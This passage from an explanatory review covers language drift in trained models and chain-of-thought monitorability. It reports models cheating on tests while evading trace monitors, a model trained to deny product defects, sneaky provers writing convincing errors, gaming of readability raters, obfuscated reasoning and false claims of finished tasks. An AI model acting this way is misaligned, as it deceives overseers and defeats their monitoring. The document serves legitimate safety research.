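The fluency term restored the punctuation and left the use of nouns and verbs unchanged, but made the sender drop more adjectives. In the jacket example, the sender trained with this term wrote "a old man in a jacket looking on the table", omitting the colour, which was also missing from the German. This sender's messages were slightly more probable as English than those of the sender trained with both terms, but further from the correct translation. Its captions also contained scattered quotation marks, which are common in the text that language models learn from but rare in captions.

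A fluency score cannot ensure that a message is accurate, because it doesn't measure whether the text matches what it is supposed to describe. Lee and colleagues give the example of a sender that should report two elephants and a lion but instead writes that democracy is a political system. The KL penalty that Lazaridou and colleagues used had the same limitation, and their sender wrote good English about the wrong thing. Grounding partly solves this problem by checking the words against a picture or something else outside the text, but a step in a mathematical proof has no picture to check against.

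### Mixing human examples into the training

Another approach is to keep training the model on human text while it learns the task:

loss = task loss + α × loss on human examples

Lowe, Gupta and colleagues (2020) call the general approach *supervised self-play* in *On the interaction between supervision and self-play in emergent communication*, and found that the order of training matters. In a toy game with ten meanings and ten words, agents that first learned some of the human words filled in the rest sensibly. Agents that first invented a code and then learned the same human words ended up with different words for the same meaning and could no longer solve the task.

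Training on human language only at the start wasn't enough, however. In a game with pictures and English captions, Lowe and colleagues alternated between training agents on the task and training them on human examples. The agents' performance with human captions usually fell after each round of the task, then recovered and rose further after the next round of examples. Agents that got all their human examples first and then trained only on the task did much worse. Combining 50 separately trained agents into one did better than training a single agent, probably because each of the 50 had drifted in its own way.

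*Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020) compared several methods in the same translation game. The last column shows how often a separate model picked the right picture out of 20 from the English message, where guessing would give 5%.

| Training | German BLEU | English BLEU | Right picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before joint training | 15.7 | 29.4 | 21.9% |
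| Task alone | 27.1 | 14.5 | 9.7% |
| Task alone, with a cap on message length | 26.9 | 23.4 | 18.9% |
| Human examples, α = 0.1 | 27.4 | 19.2 | 13.6% |
| Human examples, α = 1 | 27.4 | 29.7 | 23.7% |
| Human examples, α = 5 | 24.6 | 30.8 | 23.5% |
| Seeded iterated learning | 28.3 | 29.4 | 21.7% |

Human examples with α = 1, which seemed to solve the problem with almost no downside, failed when training ran longer. A follow-up paper, *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020), found that the English collapsed suddenly and reproducibly after about 150,000 steps. A larger α only delayed the collapse and lowered the German score.

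Lu and colleagues suspect a mismatch between the human examples, which came from talks, and the task, which used captions. Early in training, the updates from the two losses were unrelated, but around the time of the collapse they began to point in opposite directions. This is a correlation, and Lu and colleagues say the exact mechanism is unclear.

Human examples also protect against a different failure than a KL penalty does. Training on them penalizes a model for giving human text a low probability, whereas the usual KL penalty penalizes it for writing text that the reference model finds unlikely. A model might write exactly like the reference half the time and write gibberish the other half. If the reference gives all gibberish together a probability of 10⁻³⁰, the loss on human-like examples rises by only ln 2, about 0.7, while the KL penalty is about 34. Human examples therefore keep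 a model able to write English but do little to limit what else it writes.

When Lu and colleagues tried the KL penalty with a caption-writing language model as the reference, however, both the English and the German came out worse than with no protection. They blame the part of the penalty that rewards randomness. When they removed that part, which leaves essentially the fluency score of Lee and colleagues, the sender did better than the unprotected one but still drifted more than with Lu and colleagues' own method.

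### Letting a less drifted copy learn from a drifted one

That method, *seeded iterated learning*, borrows from research on how languages change as each generation learns from the one before. In the translation game it worked like this:

1. Copy the current sender (the "student") to make a "teacher".
2. Train the teacher on the task with a receiver for 4,000 steps, during which its English begins to drift.
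3. Have the teacher translate French sentences, and train the student to imitate the results for 200 steps.
4. Give the student's receiver 300 steps to adapt, then make a new teacher from the improved student.

The imitation phase lasts only 200 steps, which is supposed to let the student learn the teacher's regular patterns but not all of its quirks. After most rounds, the student's English was more probable than its teacher's, which supports this idea. In a simpler game, a student that copied the teacher's full probabilities, not just its top choices, began to lose the original language when the imitation went on too long.

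Seeded iterated learning got the best German score in the table and kept the English score at its starting level, without using any human text after the first stage. But it suppressed the drift only while it ran. When Lu and colleagues switched to ordinary training after 20,000, 40,000 or 60,000 steps, the English score dropped sharply while the German score kept improving.

Some of the output was also strange in ways the averages don't show. For "the skiers are in front of the lodge", the sender wrote "the dataare are ahead of the datad". It used "datad" in several other captions too, apparently in place of words it hadn't learned. Senders trained with human examples used "kind" as a filler instead, as in "two women looking at many houses in the kind". A reader would notice "datad" immediately, but might take longer to recognize "kind" as filler because it is a real word.

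Twenty-two people compared the translations in pairs. They preferred either protected sender to the unprotected one in 84% to 88% of comparisons, but the comparison between the two methods was inconclusive. The follow-up by Lu and colleagues found another weakness of seeded iterated learning. Its senders gave real human translations a lower probability than senders trained with human examples did. Training the teacher on human examples as well produced the best English score and avoided the late collapse.

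### DeepSeek-R1's supervised start

DeepSeek's method for R1 looks much like seeded iterated learning, except that it filters the text with rules and people instead of a short imitation phase. A model trained by reinforcement learning wrote solutions, DeepSeek cleaned them up, and the original base model, which had not drifted, learned from the result before its own reinforcement learning began. *DeepSeek-R1* describes two such rounds. The first used a few thousand of R1-Zero's solutions. The second used about 600,000 reasoning traces from an intermediate version of R1, plus 200,000 other examples.

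Lu and colleagues had found that going back to the original model each time quickly stalled progress on the task. DeepSeek may have avoided this because it used far more examples to transfer what the drifted model had learned.

Creating the supervised data took 5,000 GPU hours, about 3% of the 147,000 that DeepSeek reports for R1-Zero and R1 together, not counting the human annotators' work. Accuracy did not obviously suffer. R1 scored 79.8% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 77.9% for R1-Zero, but R1 also had more training, so the scores don't isolate the effect of the readable start.

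The experiments by Lowe and colleagues suggest that a model's initial readability fades with further training, and R1's history is consistent with this. R1 began mixing languages again during later reinforcement learning, so DeepSeek also rewarded it for keeping to one language.

### Paying a model to stick to one language

For each trace, DeepSeek added this to the reward:

language reward = words in the target language / all words

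A 200-word trace with ten Chinese words gets a language reward of 0.95 instead of 1. Since a correct answer is worth 1, those ten words still increase the expected total reward if they raise the chance of a correct answer by more than 5 percentage points. The language reward therefore mostly discourages language switches that don't help the model answer correctly. It has a stronger effect on questions that the model always gets right. All 16 responses in a group then get the same reward for correctness, and because training divides by the group's standard deviation, even a small difference in language can decide which responses it reinforces.

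DeepSeek tested the reward on a smaller model with 7 billion parameters. Without the reward, language consistency gradually worsened during training. With it, consistency stayed stable, mathematics scores were comparable, and coding scores fell slightly. DeepSeek kept the reward because people prefer readable output.

Later training recipes penalize language mixing more harshly. *Think Natively* (2025) subtracts 1 from the reward unless a language detector finds only the question's language in both the reasoning and the answer. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) penalizes mixing on English prompts in one stage of training. If the response, including the reasoning trace, contains any non-English token, its reward is 10 points below the lowest in the batch. Under these rules, one foreign word can lower the reward as much as a hundred would, so switching languages isn't worthwhile even when it would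 help.

A strict language rule works only as well as the detector that enforces it. *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026) reports that when the *Think Natively* method also used a stronger model to judge the quality of the reasoning, the model being trained often mixed in Chinese and English words because it reasoned better in those languages. It included enough of the target language to pass the detector, but the resulting text was harder to read than text written entirely in English would have been.

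A language count, whether strict or lenient, can't detect a change in what words mean. For example, o3 was writing entirely in English when it used "watchers" to mean whatever was grading it.

### Do current recipes still use the KL penalty?

A KL penalty covers everything the model writes, so developers don't have to list forbidden languages. In practice, developers have weakened or dropped it.

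DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps and replaced its reference model every 400. It explains that a model can move far from its starting point over thousands of steps, and that updating the reference balances exploration against stability. The updates remove most of the protection against slow drift. Suppose that at some point in its reasoning a model writes an odd word with a probability of one in a million, and that this probability doubles between updates. After 19 updates, or 7,600 steps, the model writes the word about half the time. Its divergence from the original model at that point in the text would be about 6.5, although its divergence from the latest reference would never have exceeded 0.16.

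*DAPO* (2025), a widely used open recipe, leaves out the penalty on the grounds that a model learning to write long traces can diverge far from its starting point, so restraining it is unnecessary. *Gazal-R1* (2025), a medical model, also set the penalty's weight to zero. The stated reasons are that the model diverges with or without the penalty and that keeping a reference copy takes computing power.

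*On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) gives a more principled argument for dropping the penalty. Developers originally needed it because they scored answers with a learned model, which is reliable only for text similar to its training data. A program that checks answers doesn't have this limit. The argument is convincing about wrong scores, but odd wording doesn't cause wrong scores, so the argument is irrelevant to whether the penalty keeps text readable.

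Others keep the penalty for reasons that have little to do with readability. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) combines it with periodic updates of the reference to keep long training runs stable and the model's output varied. *APO* (2025) compared runs with and without the penalty on a model that handles images and text. Without it, the model learned faster at first but then started to forget earlier knowledge and got worse, and it scored lower on general benchmarks throughout. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), removing the penalty made a standard training method collapse when rewards were rare. The reference in that experiment was a recent snapshot of the model being trained, and that model had never learned human language.

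None of these arguments involves readability. The only direct measurement comes from *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), which tested two strengths of the penalty as a comparison for its own method. The weaker model from before reinforcement learning served as both the reference and the reader.

| Weight of the penalty | Accuracy working alone | Legibility to the weaker model | Accuracy when the weaker model shares the work |
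|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 (the usual setting) | Preserved | No improvement | About the same as without a penalty |
| 0.1 | More than 5 points lower | Best of all the methods tested | Lowest of all the methods tested |

The usual setting evidently does nothing for legibility, as expected from a penalty so small that a slight gain in reward outweighs it. The good legibility score at 0.1 is weaker evidence than it looks, because the score measures how unpredictable the text is to the weaker model, and the penalty reduces almost the same quantity. When the two models had to solve problems together, the more familiar text didn't help, though the stronger model had also become worse at the task. The experiment didn't include human readers. A weight between 0.001 and 0.1 might work better than either.

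### Filtering traces before reusing them

Developers often train a new model on an older one's reasoning, and they can remove unreadable text first. DeepSeek did so in both of its supervised rounds, and in the first it also had another model translate the reasoning into the language of the question.

A filter can stop a new model from inheriting an older model's odd habits if enough clean traces exist. It doesn't change the older model, so it doesn't help people who have to oversee that model. It also can't prevent new drift when reinforcement learning resumes.

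That condition is hard to meet with long traces. Suppose an odd word appears at random once every 2,000 tokens. R1's mathematics examples averaged about 6,100 tokens, and only about 5% of traces that long would contain no odd word. At 1,400 tokens, about half would contain none. A strict filter would therefore discard most long traces and keep the short ones, which tend to come from easier problems. This may be why OpenAI, if it did train GPT-5 on o3's reasoning, didn't filter out words like "illusions" first, since it might have had to discard nearly every trace.

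Rewriting the traces avoids this waste. It works well for foreign words, because a translator can recover their meaning, but less well for semantic drift. A rewriter that takes "Redwood" to be the name of an organization will leave the word unchanged, and the new model will learn to use it with the drifted meaning.

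## Can a model be rewarded for being understood?

A KL penalty or a supply of human examples keeps text close to human language, but neither ensures that anybody can use it. Some researchers therefore add a reader to the training and reward the writer when the reader uses the text successfully. The reader is usually another program, since people are too slow to score millions of messages. These methods help people only if they can also use the text that the program can use.

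### Several partners instead of one

Two agents that train only with each other can easily settle on private meanings. Jacob, Lewis and Andreas (2021), in *Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift*, analyse how this happens in a small game. An instructor sees a triangle or a square and sends "push red" or "push blue", and an executor then pushes one of two buttons. Triangles call for red and squares for blue. Let i be the probability that the instructor sends the right words, and e the probability that the executor follows their ordinary meaning. Training changes them in proportion to

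change in i: e − ½
change in e: i − ½

Suppose the executor starts with a fair grasp of English (e = 0.6) and the instructor with a poor one (i = 0.3). The executor then gets more reward by doing the opposite of what the words mean, so e falls. Once e is below ½, the instructor also gets more reward by using the words backwards, and the pair ends up using "red" to mean blue. This happens whenever i + e starts below 1.

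Jacob and colleagues then add a second instructor whose task reverses the rule, so that triangles call for blue. Both instructors start with the same tendencies, so if the first sends the right words 30% of the time, the second does so 70% of the time. The executor gets the right words half the time overall, so at first training pushes it neither toward English nor away from it. Both instructors adapt to an executor that still follows English slightly more often than not. As they improve, the executor gains from following English more closely. Jacob and colleagues prove that in this game the executor never drifts if e starts above ½.

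All three agents could still earn the maximum with "red" and "blue" swapped, just as any of the 120 codes in the five-word game earned full marks. But a private meaning that suits one instructor now loses points with the other, and training in small steps doesn't switch all three agents to the new code at once. The proof also relies on exactly opposite tasks and identical starting points, which real training wouldn't have.

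Jacob and colleagues tested the idea in MiniRTS, a strategy game in which the instructor sends orders such as "attack with dragon" and the executor controls the units. Both agents first learned from 5,392 games played by pairs of people, then trained on wins and losses. The instructor could only choose among 500 common human orders, which kept the grammar from drifting but still let the meanings drift. Some executors trained with one instructor and others with three, each playing under different rules about which units beat which. The researchers then paired the executors with instructors they had not trained with and measured how often they won.

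| Unfamiliar instructor | Executor trained with one instructor | Same, with three times as many games | Executor trained with three instructors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned only from people | 48.4% | 59.2% | 60.7% |
| Trained under rule variant D | 74.8% | 85.9% | 88.3% |
| Trained under rule variant E | 57.5% | 68.7% | 72.9% |
| Trained under rule variant F | 73.2% | 83.8% | 87.3% |

The last two columns give the fairest comparison, because an executor with three instructors played three times as many games in total. Most of the improvement evidently came from the extra practice, and variety added between 1.5 and 4.2 points.

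Jacob and colleagues tested drift more directly by checking which unit the executor built when an order named one. They added up the rates of wrong builds across the unit types, so perfect obedience would score 0. The total was 2.98 with one instructor and 1.98 with three, so drift was lower but still large. Some of the drift occurred because spearmen were slightly stronger than swordsmen, so an executor that misread "swordman" as "spearman" won more games. Extra partners discourage such a misreading only if it loses games for some of them.

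### Solutions that a weaker model can check

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) used a reader much weaker than the writer. For comparison, they first trained a model from the GPT-4 family on grade-school mathematics with a reward for correct answers alone. Its solutions grew longer as it solved each problem in several ways, and later became largely unintelligible, though the answers were still right. A small KL penalty throughout training did not prevent this.

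The researchers then gave people 45 seconds per solution to judge whether it was correct. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) reports that these people made nearly twice as many errors on the highly optimized solutions as on less optimized ones. This is some of the best evidence that rewarding only the answer can make text harder for people to use, since most later studies used language models as the readers.

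The remedy was a game played over several rounds. In each round, a small *verifier*, typically with about a thousandth of the large model's pretraining compute, learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. The large model, or *prover*, then trains in two roles. Both reward solutions that the verifier rates highly, but the solutions must be correct in the helpful role and incorrect in the sneaky role. The next verifier trains on examples from both roles, so the same trick is less likely to work again.

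In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. An early sneaky solution gave 5 × 9 as 36. A later one gave Shawna's age as 3 × 5 and her father's as 5 × 15, which is 75. Its arithmetic is correct, so a reader has to go back to the question to find the mistake.

By the end of the game, people could judge the helpful prover's solutions about as accurately as those of the model before training, and the prover had become substantially better at mathematics. But its accuracy rose only about half as much as it did with training for correctness alone. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a *legibility tax*. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts the accuracy at about 60% after the game and 80% after training for correctness alone.

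Training with a verifier that had a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute was unstable and produced weak provers with poor legibility. A verifier as large as the prover led to accurate solutions that were hard to read. A strong verifier may be able to follow text that people can't, so it puts little pressure on the prover to write clearly. Kirchner and colleagues add that a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier that resembles it.

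The game also trains a model to write convincing mistakes. People became worse at spotting the sneaky prover's errors over the rounds, although that result comes from a pilot study with design flaws. The method also needs problems with known answers, because without them nobody can tell which solutions to reward as correct.

Some of the legibility tax may come from using the same text to solve a problem and to explain the solution. Kirchner and colleagues suggested having one model solve the problem and another write up the solution, and Kim and Lee tried this with small models. Their solver got 57.0% of the problems right. A separate translator, rewarded for writing checkable solutions that kept the solver's answer, got 56.9%. A single model trained in their version of the original game got 22.3%, perhaps partly because it could not reason before writing its proof. Kim and Lee did not test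 whether people found the translations easier to check.

A translator is more useful for learning whether an answer is right than for learning how the solver reached it. Kim and Lee call a translation faithful if it ends in the same answer as the solver's, so a translator can get a perfect score with an argument the solver never used.

### Rewarding a trace for predicting the output

In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar and colleagues reward the reasoning trace itself, without a second reader or known answers. They start from the idea that a monitor can use a trace only if it contains information about what the model goes on to do. For a prompt X, a trace Z and an output O, *conditional mutual information* measures this:

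I(O; Z | X) = average of log [p(o | x, z) / p(o | x)]

The fraction compares the probability of the output given the trace and the prompt with its probability given the prompt alone. If the trace makes the output no easier to predict, the logarithm is 0.

To estimate this during training, the model writes n responses to the same prompt. The reward for response i is

rᵢ = (1/|oᵢ|) × [log p(oᵢ | x, zᵢ) − log (average of p(oᵢ | x, zₖ) over all n traces)]

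where |oᵢ| is the number of tokens in the output. The model thus checks how much likelier the output is after its own trace than after a typical trace for that prompt.

Suppose a model writes four traces for a multiple-choice question, and one of them leads to the one-token answer "C". If C has a probability of 80% after that trace and 10%, 5% and 5% after the others, the average is 25% and the reward is ln(0.8/0.25), or about 1.16. A vague trace after which C is no more likely than average gets a reward of 0. An excellent trace also gets 0 if the model would have answered C with the same confidence after all four, so in that case the reward is the same for a good explanation and an empty one.

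The calculation uses only the model's own probabilities, so nobody has to label outputs as safe or unsafe. It also uses no monitor whose weaknesses the model could learn to exploit. Anwar and colleagues present this as a way to avoid training against the monitor.

But a reasoning trace can carry information about a model's answer without being readable. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) had already shown that mutual information between the trace and the answer is necessary for monitoring but not sufficient. A model could write "apple" whenever it was about to answer C and "pear" whenever it was about to answer D. Its traces would predict its answers perfectly, but a person reading them would not know what they meant.

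To discourage such codes, the later paper adds a constraint:

χ² divergence between p(o | x, z) now and p(o | x, z) before this training ≤ ε

Like KL divergence, χ² divergence measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The constraint compares how the old and new versions of the model continue from the same trace. The old version would have been unlikely to answer C after "apple", so the constraint penalizes the new version for giving the word that meaning. It penalizes changes to what follows a given trace, but doesn't restrict which traces the model writes. An ordinary KL penalty on the whole response would restrict both.

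The constraint preserves whatever meanings words had in the starting model, including private ones. If the model already used "watchers" to mean its graders, this training would not discourage that.

Anwar and colleagues also treat the most informative quarter of the traces in each group as equally good. A model then can't score well by making only its best traces more informative.

### Three models with damaged traces

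The researchers tested the method on three models whose traces they had deliberately made less useful. One was the GPT-OSS-120B model that had learned to reason briefly. On science questions, the new training recovered 56% of the lost monitorability and kept 80% of the token savings. On competition mathematics, it recovered only 24% and kept 73%. Raters from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all scored the science traces higher, by 0.18 to 0.19 points on a scale from 0 to 4. Simply rewarding longer traces was competitive, so this experiment provides little evidence about whether the more elaborate reward is necessary.

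The second model was a small Qwen model that Anwar and colleagues had trained to pass the programming tests it could see while evading a monitor that read its traces. It often wrote programs that failed hidden tests. The third was a version of GPT-OSS-120B that played a customer-support agent. It had learned from synthetic documents to conceal product defects, and from others that a monitor might read its reasoning and that it could be shut down. It then denied defects without clearly revealing its strategy, even though training had never penalized its traces.

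| Measure | Before | New reward with constraint | New reward without constraint | Reward for length instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding: programs that cheat | 86.3% | 26.6% | 10.7% | 64.4% |
| Coding: programs that solve the task | 11.2% | 48.6% | 20.7% | 26.5% |
| Coding: cheats the monitor catches | 1.4% | 37.4% | 54.5% | 3.9% |
| Coding: false alarms | 2.9% | 3.9% | 20.1% | 3.0% |
| Support: replies that deny a defect | 55.6% | 24.5% | 0% | 15.8% |
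| Support: denials the monitor catches | 39.5% | 93.1% | None left to catch | 38.8% |

In the coding experiment, undetected cheating fell from about 85 programs in 100 to about 17, mostly because the model cheated less. The monitor still missed most of the remaining cheats. The drop in cheating is surprising because the reward ignored whether the programs worked. Anwar and colleagues found the cause by swapping traces between the old and new versions of the model. The old version could already write correct code when it continued from a suitable trace, and the new one wrote such traces more often. They call this *replacement*, as opposed to *revelation*, in which the behaviour stays the same and the trace becomes more open about it.

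The support model's traces hardly changed in length, so longer reasoning can't explain why the monitor caught more denials. The low denial rate in the last column is misleading because the model trained for length refused to answer two thirds of the time. Without the constraint that keeps a model close to its starting point, the support model stopped lying altogether, but the coding model solved fewer tasks and set off far more false alarms. The constraint is evidently less useful when the model is deceptive to begin with.

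Anwar and colleagues also trained a small, undamaged DeepSeek model. They gave a monitor part of a trace and had it predict whether the final answer to a potentially harmful request would be safe. After training, the monitor's balanced accuracy (50% is chance) rose from 63.8% to 74.6% on one benchmark and by about 5 points on two others. The traces became slightly shorter. The evidence that this training makes reasoning matter more to the answer is weaker. On science questions, the share of undamaged GPT-OSS-120B's traces that had at least one influential passage rose from 41.9% to 45.5% at most, well within the margin of error.

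A model could easily earn this reward by copying its answer into the trace. When the researchers deleted such copies, the monitors did almost as well. In the coding task, the starting model often described a general solution and then wrote a program that handled only the visible tests. After training, its traces more often described what the program did.

These tests used language models as readers, and the objective mainly addresses missing information. Anwar and colleagues say that legibility and monitors' mistakes need separate work. They also leave open whether the gains survive further training or deliberate evasion. The method is hard to apply to long tasks with many actions, because scoring alternative continuations at each step takes a lot of compute.

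Other advances in training may limit the benefit of rewarding informative traces. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can make models better at controlling what their traces contain, as well as at reasoning without a trace. A reward for informative traces would help little if it also taught models to hide information on demand. Anwar and colleagues found no meaningful increase in this ability on science questions once they accounted for trace length.

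### What a model learns from a readability score

It would be simpler to have a language model rate each trace for readability and add the rating to the reward. An experiment that did the opposite shows how this can go wrong. *Training Qwen-1.5B with a CoT legibility penalty*, a LessWrong post, describes an attempt to make a small model solve mathematics problems with reasoning that did not look like mathematics. Claude 3.5 Haiku rated the illegibility of each trace from 0 to 1, and in two of the runs the reward was

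(0.5 + illegibility × (1 + correctness)) × correct format

The two runs started from the same partly trained model but used different raters. The weaker rater had instructions to ignore irrelevant padding, but the model still fooled it by writing a long stretch of nonsense, such as "endurance riches endurance", before an ordinary readable solution. The combination earned points for both illegibility and the correct answer.

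The stronger rater had to pick out the lines that looked most like normal mathematical reasoning and rate only those. The trick no longer worked, and the model instead wrote strings such as "We using the we utilize these" that were nearly the same for every problem and did not help it find the answer. The reward formula partly explains this, because it gives 1.5 to a completely illegible trace with a wrong answer and only 0.5 to a completely readable one with a correct answer.

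In another run, which gave no reward for wrong answers, the model kept reasoning in normal mathematics and raised its score from the weak rater by repeating its last line until it ran out of space. None of the runs produced reasoning that was both unreadable and useful, even though the longest lasted about 4,000 steps and generated roughly a billion tokens.

This is mildly reassuring about drift, because it suggests that a small model can't easily find a useful private code even when rewarded for one. The post warns against reading much into the result, because the model was weak and the search for good training settings was limited. One commenter expected that a model would need to be 10 to 1,000 times larger to succeed.

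The difference between the raters matters more for readability rewards. If padding can make readable reasoning look illegible, a respectable explanation could presumably make an uninformative trace look clear. Kirchner and colleagues saw a related problem when they rewarded provers only for convincing the verifier. With enough training, the provers' accuracy collapsed while the verifier's scores stayed high. A flawed pilot study also found that people did not get significantly better at judging the solutions.

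The main objection to scoring traces is that the score can improve without the trace becoming more informative. DeepSeek's reward for keeping to one language is relatively safe from this because it doesn't depend on what the model discloses in the trace, but for the same reason it can't lead the model to disclose more. The rewards for causally important reasoning that Yu and colleagues tested are harder to satisfy with style alone, though a model could inflate one of them by copying the question.

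The danger is greatest when the score depends on whether the trace reveals misbehaviour, because training against a monitor can teach a model to misbehave in ways the monitor doesn't detect. In *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) therefore take the responses in which the monitor detects cheating and confine what the model learns from them to a separate set of parameters, which they remove after training. In small models with simple monitors, this prevented some cheating that the monitors had missed.

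### Is it enough to leave the trace alone?

Developers could try to avoid the problem by showing the grader only the outputs, not the trace. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, a paper at the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, finds that this can still produce traces that hide misbehaviour, for two reasons.

The same parameters usually produce both the reasoning trace and the output, so a model that learns to keep suspicious statements out of its outputs may also learn to leave them out of its reasoning.

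The trace also affects what comes after it. Suppose 80% of a model's outputs look suspicious after a trace that openly plans to cheat, but only 30% do after an innocent-looking trace. If each suspicious output loses one point, outputs that follow the innocent-looking trace score half a point higher on average, even though no grader has read the trace. Reinforcement learning then makes innocent-looking traces more common. The model may still cheat in the outputs that don't look suspicious.

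So even if a developer says it did not grade traces, training may still have shaped them. This complicates the debate over Gemini, Grok and other models with clean traces, because ordinary training for polite and safe outputs could have affected their reasoning too. Anwar and colleagues cite later work in which obfuscation learned this way carried over to tasks the model had not trained on.

The paper tests a remedy for each cause. One uses separate models for the trace and the output, so that what is learned about outputs doesn't affect the trace through shared parameters. The other applies the penalty for a bad output only to the output's tokens, so the innocent-looking trace in the example would no longer get credit for the half point. In two of the three settings, the remedies made traces easier to monitor than ordinary training did, without reducing task performance.

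## What does unreadable text mean for people who oversee AI systems?

An overseer who sees only a model's actions often has to guess the reasons for them. If a coding agent deletes a failing test, it may be cheating or just tidying up, and the reasoning trace can show which. In 2025 the joint position paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability* recommended that developers invest in reading traces alongside their other safety methods, but acknowledged that some misbehaviour would still go unnoticed. Later that year OpenAI measured how well this kind of monitoring works.

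### What overseers gain from reading traces

*Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict a particular property of a model's behaviour, such as whether it will cause harm. The trace doesn't have to faithfully record the model's internal computation, as long as the monitor can predict the property from it. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes 13 evaluations of three kinds.

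*Intervention* tests change one thing in the input and check whether the monitor detects its influence. For example, suppose a model answers D on a multiple-choice question 25% of the time, but 85% of the time when a note says that a Stanford professor chose D. The note must be responsible for at least 60 of every 85 D answers, so the monitor gets the maximum sensitivity score if it attributes 71% of them to the note. This standard is lenient, because a model that follows the note 80% of the time and otherwise guesses would produce the same figures, and the note would then be responsible for 80 of the 85.

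*Process* tests use problems that can be solved in only a few ways, such as working out the speed of a muon that travels 1,000 metres before it decays. Human experts listed the valid methods, and when the model gets the right answer, the monitor should be able to find one of them in the trace. In one trace, the model seemed to be using the Chinese remainder theorem, but the trace failed because the text was too confusing to show this clearly.

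*Outcome-property* tests check whether the monitor can predict something that a program or a judge can establish independently. For example, if code passes all the tests for an impossible programming task, the model must have cheated.

The basic score for a monitor is

score = true-positive rate × true-negative rate

The true-positive rate is the share of real cases that the monitor flags, and the true-negative rate is the share of harmless cases that it passes. A monitor that flags 90% of cheating responses and passes 80% of honest ones scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Flipping a coin scores 0.25, and flagging everything scores 0. Accuracy would be a worse measure because it depends on how often a model misbehaves. If 5 in 100 responses involve cheating, a monitor that flags nothing is 95% accurate but scores 0 on this measure.

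(Intervention tests use an adjusted version of this formula. Process tests count only true positives, because a wrong answer can come from a valid method and a slip in the arithmetic.)

Guan and colleagues used GPT-5 Thinking as the monitor. It did much better when given only the monitored model's reasoning trace than when given only its actions and final answers, and it generally did best when given all three. Longer traces were usually easier to monitor.

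Traces were less useful for misbehaviour that takes little thought, such as simple lies. In some tests the model's tools failed and it claimed to have finished the task anyway, and some of the traces contained no sign of the lie. The monitor also did very badly on a test of whether a model agreed with users to please them.

Monitors that could read the trace also improved faster as they reasoned for longer. Developers may need this improvement, since they might have to rely on a weaker model they trust to monitor a stronger one they don't. Guan and colleagues also asked models afterwards whether they had used a hint or done something "sketchy". The models' reasoning about that question gave the monitor more information than their replies did.

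### Does readability matter if the monitor is a model?

Guan and colleagues point out that a trace in French is useless to a monitor that can't read French, even if it contains everything the monitor needs. Most monitors are now language models, which can understand French, Chinese and a fair amount of gibberish. Gemini 3.1 Pro understood BabelTele far better than university students did, and o3's strange traces were about as informative to GPT-5 Thinking as o1's.

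Guan and colleagues therefore see no need for a separate legibility test, because the monitor's score should fall if odd wording hides something relevant. This is reasonable for the properties they test, but a lower score doesn't show whether the trace was garbled or simply left something out. A monitor from the same developer may also understand vocabulary that an outside auditor can't, in which case the score would stay high even though the auditor couldn't follow the trace.

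Emmons and colleagues measured readability for people because they regard it as a lower bound on monitorability, reasoning that a capable model should be able to follow anything a person can. That makes sense for broken grammar and mixed languages, but it is less convincing for semantic drift, because a person and a model may both find a sentence clear and both misunderstand it. For example, o3 wrote "watchers" for whatever was grading it, which would hardly have affected a legibility rating.

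The damage depends on what the monitor has to detect. Who the "watchers" are probably doesn't matter for deciding whether a model falsified a log, but it matters a lot for deciding whether the model behaved well because it thought someone was grading it. Suppose 100 traces discuss grading, and the monitor would normally catch 90 of them. If 40 of the traces use only drifted words and the monitor misses all of those, it catches 54. With a true-negative rate of 95%, its score (the true-positive rate times the true-negative rate) drops from 0.86 to 0.51.

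A developer could give the monitor a glossary of words whose meanings have drifted, but someone has to find those words first. For o3, that took extensive manual review.

People also need to read traces themselves when they check a monitor's alarms or investigate an incident. If a monitor flags a garbled passage as describing sabotage, a reviewer who can't read the passage has to rely on the monitor's interpretation.

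### Can a filter catch strange text?

Garbled prompts are fairly easy to detect because they are improbable. A *perplexity filter* runs incoming prompts through a language model and rejects those with perplexity above a threshold. In experiments by Kervadec and colleagues, garbled prompts had a perplexity of about 30,000 and human ones about 400, so a threshold of 5,000 would separate typical examples of the two.

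The filter has to look at short stretches of text, however. Take a 200-token request with a perplexity of 20, followed by a 20-token garbled suffix with a perplexity of 30,000. The perplexity of the whole text is

exp[(200 × ln 20 + 20 × ln 30,000) / 220] ≈ 39

That is quite ordinary. A filter that checks 20 tokens at a time would find the suffix immediately, but it would also block a larger number of harmless prompts that contain product codes, rare names or computer output. An attacker can respond by searching for more fluent prompts. The experiments with fluency penalties and *BayesPrompt* showed that such prompts exist, although they may work less well.

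A filter is much less useful for reasoning traces. Suppose a reference model gives "graders" a probability of 1 in 100 at some point in a 1,000-token trace and "watchers" a probability of 1 in 10,000. Writing "watchers" instead of "graders" raises the perplexity of the whole trace by about 0.5%, far less than the normal variation between traces. In a story about a treatment plant, "watchers" might be at least as likely as "graders".

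The choice of reference model also matters more for traces. The model that wrote a trace will usually assign high probability to its own writing habits, so the filter needs a different model, such as a copy from before reinforcement learning. That copy may assign low probability to any terse technical reasoning, readable or not.

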